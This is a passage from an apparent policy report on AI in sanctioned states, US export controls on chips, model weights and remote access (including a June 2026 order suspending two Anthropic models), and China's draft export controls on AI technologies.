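Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work. The team has no UN mandate, and China and Russia are not members. Anyone can still search journals for joint papers, but it is now harder to press a Chinese university or ministry for an explanation.

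### North Korean drones and Russian help

In March 2025 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI. He called for unmanned equipment and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. In September he inspected more drones and again ordered faster development of AI.

State media published pictures of the drones hitting targets, but a picture cannot show whether a trained model, an operator or a programmed route guided the drone. No outside investigator has publicly reported examining one of these drones. The claims could still be true, because a small commercial computer like the one in the upgraded Shahed can recognise vehicles and is easier to smuggle than a server.

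Russia has agreed in principle to help North Korea with AI. The partnership treaty that the two countries signed in June 2024 lists AI among the fields for joint research. Russia remains bound by Resolution 2321, so it would have to notify the UN sanctions committee of ordinary AI projects and get the committee's approval for those in aerospace.

The evidence that Russia has given North Korea military help is stronger than the evidence that it has helped with AI. In 2025 the new monitoring team reported that Russia had supplied North Korea with air defence and jamming equipment, and had shared data that improved its missiles' guidance. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said in June that Russia was helping North Korea to produce Shahed-type drones. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so Budanov is not a neutral source, and a basic Shahed does not need AI. North Korean soldiers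 also faced drones while fighting for Russia, and probably learned tactics that they could not have learned from research papers. There is still no public evidence that Russia has given North Korea a trained AI model or its training data.

### What sanctions stopped and what they could not

Sanctions have affected Iran and North Korea in similar ways, but the legal restrictions on North Korea are much broader. The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections, target its nuclear and missile work but do not suspend scientific cooperation in general.

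| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No legal access to advanced US chips; imports through other countries, in unknown numbers | UN ban on computers and chips; amount smuggled unknown |
| Hosted services | Hackers have used Gemini and ChatGPT | University researchers and job fraudsters appear to have used ChatGPT |
| Foreign partners | Few exchanges; Russian and Chinese surveillance technology | Some joint papers, mainly with China; research treaty with Russia |
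| Papers and open models | Available to anyone with an internet connection | Available to the few with permission to go online |

Sanctions matter most when they restrict access to chips. A single server with eight H100s would take more than two decades to train the hypothetical 40-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, but it could train an existing 32-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of Persian or Korean text in about a week. Controls that limit a country to a handful of servers can therefore prevent it from training a competitive model from scratch, but they do little to stop it from adapting someone else's model.

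Iran has probably obtained more hardware than that. According to an EU report described by Iran International, Iran's AI-related hardware comes mainly from the UAE, as well as China, Turkey and India. Hardware still seems scarce, given the delays to the GPU farm. Providers of hosted models can cut off Iranian users when they discover misuse, but by then the users may already have the code or answers they asked for.

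The loss of partners is harder to measure. Sharif's president said that no country had been willing to share AI know-how with Iran, partly because of US sanctions. But Afshin said at the prototype's launch that researchers from two unnamed foreign countries would work on the platform. Academics told Hearst that the restrictions prevented exchanges and conference trips and made it hard to pay for membership of scientific societies.

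Both governments also restrict their own researchers' access to the internet. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025) treats entrenched state control, alongside economic isolation, as a key factor in the country's AI development. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities began an 88-day internet blackout, during which an ordinary developer would have struggled to download a model or read a new paper. North Korea always restricts access to the global internet.

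Iranian engineers can often emigrate, and Afshin has presented free AI courses as part of an effort to persuade skilled people to stay. After the bombing, student groups at Sharif wrote a letter that condemned the attack but also blamed their own government and warned that "minds that leave do not return". North Korea lets very few people leave, but it sends some of its best programmers abroad to earn money for the state, and they can bring home what they learn there.

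## United States export controls on AI models and remote computing

Iranian hackers used Gemini and ChatGPT on American servers, and sanctions on chips did not stop them. Until 2025, US export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. The Commerce Department has since also tried to control model weights and access to running models, but neither attempt lasted. In November 2026 the department returned to chips, with a rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

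### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China from 2022, and to other countries of concern and Chinese companies' foreign branches from 2023. In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials argued that Chinese companies were getting round these controls by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. They also worried that a large enough cluster of chips in almost any country could train a dangerous model. The rule therefore required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions.

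| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners | No licence for companies based there, if they certify that they will meet certain conditions | No licence, subject to conditions |
| Most other countries, including the UAE | Small orders without a licence; larger ones within a national quota for 2025 to 2027; more for approved data centres | BIS would normally refuse, but companies based in the US or a partner country could store weights there securely |
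| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The existing strict rules | BIS would normally refuse |

The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Some countries with close ties to the United States, such as Poland and Israel, were not on the list.

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, entry 4E091. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to count fine-tuning towards this total, but not data collection and preparation. The E in the code classifies weights as technology instead of software, a classification that the Wassenaar lists leave open.

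BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. The comparison between TeleChat2-115B and DeepSeek-V3 showed that the proxy is rough.

The control also applied to foreign companies. If a foreign company trained a large enough closed model on chips made with US technology, it needed permission to send the weights to another country.

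### Why open weights were exempt

The rule did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It thought that open models helped small companies and independent safety researchers, and that for now these benefits outweighed the risks. Users could also fine-tune a published model without losing the exemption if they used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ further operations or 25% of a training total defined in the rule, whichever was higher. 2 × 10²⁵ operations is about four times the estimate for GigaChat 4's entire initial training.

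Another exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open model, since nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If a Chinese laboratory had released a very strong open model, American companies could have exported any weaker closed model without a licence.

These exemptions were reasonable for a control on theft, but they made the rule a weak control on proliferation. An American company would have needed a licence to give the weights of its best model to one Brazilian company, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces.

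The rule also placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models. BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. The rule would not have covered a hacker using ChatGPT or a ministry that downloaded Qwen.

### The decision not to enforce it

Exporters would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American companies and partner governments had also objected to the rule.

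The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left exporters unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026 BIS repealed most of it, including 4E091, the entry for model weights, but kept the rule's worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Since no company had to apply for a licence under 4E091, there is no evidence of how well a control on weights would have worked.

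### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for governments and selected organisations. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a written notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and normally stay confidential. BIS had often used them to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

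Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries or transfer it within one. Anthropic also needed a licence to release the models to a foreign person inside the United States, which would be a deemed export. US export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign, but Anthropic would have needed a licence to release the models to an Indian engineer working at its offices on a temporary visa, just as it would for a customer in Delhi.

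Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the order had in effect recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The dispute concerned a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown the government a way round the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts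 urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge the danger.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not mention Fable 5. The same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. That company had received no such order, so officials could evidently limit a release by asking.

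The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order had lasted eighteen days.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The main US law on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department list controlled items, require licences and change its rules without first consulting the public. The department used the listing power for the weights entry in the Diffusion Rule. No such entry was in force for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Lutnick's letter relied on two other provisions:

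- Section 4817(b)(1) of the act's codified text allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He separates three things the government might be trying to control: a model's weights, its answers and remote access to it. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, and remote access fits least well. The answers might also count as technology, since the regulations define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a hacking tool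 could be such an item.

The letter's restrictions on customers depended on access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

BIS's past positions are the best argument against that reading. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software or computing as a service, not an export, as long as the customer received no controlled code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, but none of the model's weights or code.

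The government could reply that large numbers of answers can reveal a lot, because competitors can use them for distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). But the regulations already exempt a similar case. Giving object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreign colleague in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

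The military intelligence provision was also a poor fit for a worldwide order, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered Fable 5 users with no link to those countries' intelligence services, such as a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for extending the provision to every foreign person.

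Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked power over remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* noted that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. A court might treat the bill as merely clarifying the law, but passing it would be odd if BIS already had the power.

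Sanctions law is an alternative that covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. The same exemption makes the status of GigaChat's weights uncertain.

The better view is that the department could control exports of the weights but probably could not require a licence for each foreign customer's use of the model. On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later. This restored access but left the legal question unsettled.

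### Who the order reached and missed

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can track by serial number. The order is a counterexample in one respect, because a hosted model also has a chokepoint. Its developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours. But the company had no way to turn it off for only some people. A control on access would work better if providers already checked who their customers were.

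The order did not affect people who used other models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities, and open-weight models were unaffected. American criminals in the United States also needed no licence, though in practice Anthropic's shutdown cut off all users. The order could not recover answers that users had already received in the models' first three days.

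### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Before November 2026, BIS's 2009 position allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not import. A Beijing developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Germany and download the finished weights. In early November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was seeking such an arrangement in Europe.

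BIS had taken a smaller step in January 2026. Its terms for licensing certain chips to China, set out in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The November rule went much further. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

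Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They also need one if the computing is for those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

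A Japanese company that buys chips to serve local banks, for example, needs no licence under this part of the rule. If it later rents a large share of the chips to a Beijing developer, the change of use counts as a transfer and requires a licence, even though the chips stay in the same building. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

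Computing counts as significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could train the hypothetical 40-billion-parameter model discussed earlier in about three months.

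A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing abroad to train a substantial model, though not a leading one. If it rented just under the limit from several data centres, it would need fast connections between them for a single training run, and the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. Separate sites would be more useful for fine-tuning or answering customers' questions.

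Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. BIS attached the new requirement to the chips, which are plainly controlled items, so it did not have to claim that renting out computing is itself an export. This gives the rule a firmer legal basis than the order to Anthropic had. However, Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

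### The five added countries and the exemptions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS gave "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

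US-based companies are exempt from this country-based licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, but it also places more of the chips with owners that the US government can easily inspect and punish. It does not appear to cover the separate restriction on Chinese customers, so Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a Beijing developer above the threshold. Separate terms apply to G42 in the UAE.

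Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A Chinese company with a video app can keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos to show its users. Enforcement may be difficult because the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre's owner may not know exactly what a customer is running.

Suppliers also have to find out who owns their customers. A company registered in Singapore falls under the restriction if its ultimate parent is in China, but it could still evade the restriction by hiding that parent. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations.

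The rule does not control models or their weights. A Chinese developer can still use an American model through a hosted service, if the provider allows it, or train its own on Huawei chips in China. If it has already trained a model on rented Nvidia chips, it can keep and publish the weights.

### The reported effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the private company behind the Kimi models, depends heavily on rented computing and prefers overseas suppliers. The week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the clearest sign so far that the rule has changed a company's behaviour.

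The rule's effect on Moonshot's models is less certain. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double from the usual six months to a year, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Zhipu's next model might also be delayed into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect. Both companies also faced American efforts to prevent distillation, so limited access to chips may not explain all of the delay.

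Moonshot may have had access to restricted chips by other routes. In the same July post, Kratsios said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, in breach of US export rules. Buying the servers would have required a licence, but renting time on someone else's chips in Thailand was harder to call a violation before November, given BIS's published opinions.

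Bloomberg later obtained documents that described a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If they are genuine, the new rule would make little difference to this supply, because the chips reached China even though sending them there already required a licence.

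## China's draft export controls on its own AI

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026, a month before Washington restricted the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies could still export most AI technology, and developers could still publish their models' weights, although some Chinese commentators called the draft the "China AI ban".

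### From TikTok to Manus

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they may export only with a licence. For a restricted technology, companies also need the commerce ministry's approval in principle before they start serious negotiations with a foreign buyer.

China first added AI technologies to the restricted part of its export control catalogue in August 2020. They included speech recognition, speech synthesis, software that marks exam papers, and technology that recommends content to individual users based on data analysis. The Trump administration was then trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, and much of TikTok's value lay in its recommendations. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to hand over the recommendation algorithm.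 The new entries described what a technology did and set no threshold for size or performance, so they were a poor fit for large general-purpose models.

The sale of Manus, an AI agent, revealed another gap. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026) recounts how the company behind Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and the state planning agency's security review office banned the deal in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

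Beijing prevailed in the Manus case, but only after the engineers had left and the companies had agreed a price. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes them as a way to control where AI companies move their people and shares. The catalogue would complement these rules by listing the technologies the state wants to keep. Rong sees the Manus case as an important cause of the new controls, though the ministry has not said so.

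*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) reports that officials began working on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, so it had good access and little reason to criticise. Two lawyers who took part told the account that officials had revised the technical details since a first draft a few months earlier, partly in response to companies' concerns. Companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

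### The 23 technologies

The announcement sorts the AI items into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table lists the main items, as Rong and the ministry's spokesperson describe them.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the largest or most capable models |
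| Agents | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels of planning, teamwork, tool use or fast decision-making |
| Chips and clusters | None, according to Rong | Design of advanced processors and memory; networking, fault recovery and scheduling for very large clusters |
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

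China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. "Important data" is the category one level below. Even a small model trained on either would fall under the controls.

The agent items are unusually detailed. The draft covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the steps. It also covers systems in which at least 60 agents can work together within set limits on time and disagreement, and agents that can choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time and combine several of them reliably. A separate test covers systems that make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90% of humans in standard games. Rong thinks this test is aimed at military technology,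 but notes that it could also cover the engines behind game-playing programs from Tencent and NetEase.

These figures are less precise than they look, because an agent's success rate depends heavily on the task. An agent that completes 90% of the steps in booking a trip may complete only half of the steps in repairing old software. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so without an agreed set of tasks, two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about similar products.

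The chip restrictions cover manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, which Rong considers a low threshold. They apply to designs and know-how, so a company could still sell the finished chips. The cluster items mainly concern systems with more than 10,000 accelerators. China Telecom's published training runs used about 8,000, so these items might not cover its methods even if it had not already described many of them in public reports.

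### The three tests for large models

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions, which Rong gives as follows:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the withdrawn US rule.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability has reached "a globally leading level (ranked in the top 10)".

The parameter test will probably matter more than the compute test, because Chinese developers mostly build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The parameter test appears to count all of them, so a model can meet it with a fraction of the computing needed to meet the compute test. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have to use about 830 billion parameters for each token to reach the compute test's 10²⁶ operations. GigaChat 4, whose training target is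 also 20 trillion tokens, uses 41 billion.

Several private Chinese models exceed the size threshold. 网易智能's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. China Telecom's largest TeleChat3 model is well below the threshold at 1.1 trillion, so a test based on size alone would cover the private laboratories' flagships before the state-owned company's.

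The ranking test is the least certain. Yuyuan Tantian also describes it as a capability level within the world's top ten, and neither account identifies a leaderboard or explains whether a developer's second-best model takes up a place. Rankings also change every few weeks, so a model in tenth place when its developer applies for a licence may be twelfth when the ministry replies. The parameter count spares companies from guessing what regulators think, as Yuyuan Tantian argues numerical thresholds do, but a company near the bottom of the top ten would still have to guess.

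The test covers strong models with fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Rong places DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, in the global top ten. But the controls would have little effect on it because DeepSeek has already published the weights.

### What stays free, and the licence for open release

The draft controls do not cover technology that has entered the public domain "through open-source release, academic papers or other means". A foreign ministry can therefore still download, adapt and pass on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

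Companies also need no licence to offer hosted access to restricted models. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (Phoenix News, 2026). Selling answers through an API, an app, a website or online software does not move the model. Installing a lightweight version on a customer's own device needs no licence either. China's position is the opposite of the one the US Commerce Department took in its June order to Anthropic.

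The spokesperson gave this assurance only for models in the restricted category. A model trained on core data would be in the prohibited category, so its developer could not safely assume that hosted access is allowed.

China's draft would treat publishing a restricted model for the first time as an export, a point that the Wassenaar exemption for public information leaves unclear. The draft would require a licence but grant it automatically, so a developer could export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources, or help to write international standards.

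An automatic licence would not stop a release, but officials would learn what a company was about to publish. They would also have a procedure they could make stricter later.

### Registration while the list is a draft

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies on the commerce ministry's website. The duty began on 16 October, covers exports that were then under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The announcement requires registration in four cases:

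- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry specifically tells the company to register.

The third case would cover a sale like that of Manus if the technology was still in China. The company would have to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who points out that investments and company takeovers, as well as ordinary technology sales, may now need registration.

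Registration does not seem to have blocked open releases. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad by 22 October. This is encouraging for developers, but the evidence is limited to two well-known companies in the first week, when officials were keen to calm the market.

The public comment period closed on 15 November. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision of the same catalogue, which the ministry proposed in January 2025 and adopted that July. At that pace, the AI list would become final in the spring of 2027. The ministry asked for comments on the thresholds, so the final figures may differ. The headline of Chan Ho-Him (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*,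 is premature, since only the registration duty took effect in October.

### One developer, three ways to export

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on ordinary web text and has not yet published it. The model meets the parameter test, so its core technology is restricted. The company is considering releasing the model openly, installing it on a foreign government's servers, and offering it as a hosted service.

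| What the company does | While the list is a draft | If the ministries adopt the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Registers first | Automatic licence |
| Installs unpublished weights on the foreign government's servers | Registers first | Full licence, which officials can refuse |
| Installs them on its own cloud servers abroad | Registers first if this licenses the technology for use abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
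| Sells hosted access from China | Nothing | Nothing |

The full licence is the only real obstacle, and the company could avoid most of it by publishing the weights first. Once they are published under an automatic licence, the weights are in the public domain, and the company can install the same files for the foreign government without further permission. The withdrawn US rule on model weights had a similar oddity.

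The company would still need a licence for any restricted item it kept private, such as a version fine-tuned on important data or the software that manages a cluster of more than 10,000 chips. Rong expects that if the government wanted a whole computing centre of that size, the Chinese supplier would have to apply for a licence for the package.

The draft gives less freedom to developers that don't publish their models. Baidu could sell hosted access to ERNIE 5.0 anywhere, but it would have to ask Beijing before installing the model in a foreign ministry's data centre. The draft therefore gives Chinese companies a mild reason to prefer open release or hosting to private deals with foreign governments.

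### Security, commercial advantage or bargaining

The ministry justified the controls on security grounds. Its spokesperson said that tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that non-state groups might obtain them. According to the ministry, the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and were not aimed at any country. The proposed bans fit this explanation well, since they concern malicious code, sensitive data and agents built for defence.

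The rest of the list fits it less well. A criminal is more likely to download a capable open model than to negotiate a private installation, and the draft makes open release easy. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would count as malicious code technology.

Commercial advantage explains more of the restricted items. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. Old tools can still do harm, so this makes more sense as a way to protect a lead than to prevent harm. The draft also covers 12 technologies from the solar industry, which China dominates. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, and needs to prevent "the outflow of core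 technologies". With chip designs, for example, Beijing would let companies sell the product but not teach a foreign partner to make it.

Other observers see the draft as a bargaining tool. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's competition with Washington, and Rong writes that a control list gives China leverage in international talks on AI governance. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments had just agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin discussing AI. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told China Money Network's source that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate. The US rule on data centres followed a month later, though there is no evidence that the Chinese draft prompted it.

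Officials had been drafting the list for months before Xi's visit, so the talks cannot have prompted it. The talks may have influenced when Beijing published it, and a draft with adjustable thresholds is useful in a negotiation.

China's thresholds are the same for every destination, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this approach with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals. But the spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Governments that join could therefore find it easier to get Chinese technology than those that don't.

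## How the programmes compare and which controls would have reached them

State programmes in China, Russia and the UAE have trained large language models and published enough detail for outsiders to check. Iran has a prototype platform of uncertain origin, and North Korea has produced research papers but no known large model.

| Programme | Owner | Source of chips | Reliance on foreign models | Main channel of spread | Known recipients | Strength of evidence |
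|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | Public or government-backed | Huawei for PanGu-α | Low | Papers, software and partnerships | Partner companies such as Xiaomi | Good on PanGu-α's training, thin on use |
| China Telecom | State-owned company | Nvidia at first, then Huawei | Low; borrows methods from private Chinese firms | Open weights | No named army or foreign government | Strong on training, weak on users |
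| Sber (Russia) | State-owned company | Nvidia, by unknown routes | Own weights, partly Chinese methods | Open weights | No confirmed foreign government | Good on the models; customer claims come from the seller |
| TII (UAE) | Abu Dhabi government | Nvidia, rented from Amazon | Low | Open weights | No named army or foreign government | Strong on training, weak on users |
| G42 (UAE) | State fund and American investors, with a security official as chairman | Nvidia, with US permission | Builds computing for OpenAI | Computing for customers | OpenAI (planned); Huawei (alleged) | Good on chip approvals; the Huawei claim rests on unnamed officials |
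| Iran's national platform | Government | Unknown, through other countries | Probably high | None known | Researchers in a domestic pilot | Mostly official claims |
| North Korea's laboratories | Government | Unknown | Researchers appear to have used ChatGPT | None known | None known | Papers and state media |

### Patterns and exceptions

The best-documented models are also the ones with the least information about who uses them. China Telecom, for example, has published a count of its cluster's hardware failures, but anyone can download its models' weights without giving a name. G42 is the exception, because American officials will know who rents its chips if its monitoring system works as planned. The public may still learn little about what those customers train.

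China Telecom, Sber and TII all released the weights of their flagship models. Sber wanted influence and TII spoke of open science, but anyone can copy the weights whatever the reason for their release.

Only China has a domestic supplier of chips for large training runs. The other programmes depend on Nvidia or on whatever they can import. Chip controls have therefore affected all five countries, but in very different ways. China changed suppliers, Russia searched for intermediaries, and the UAE entered a long negotiation.

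The programmes also borrow heavily from private laboratories. *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, a page by Sber's developers, describes the model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch. China Telecom's newest 285-billion-parameter model uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. A later release will add a shortcut, for which *TeleChat to Xing4* cites work by Zhipu. In China Telecom's simulations, DeepSeek's method let the model read long prompts 2.67 times as fast as before, and adding the shortcut raised that to 4.68 times. While Soviet engineers spent years working out how to copy IBM's computers, Sber and China Telecom can read the method in a paper and often download working code.

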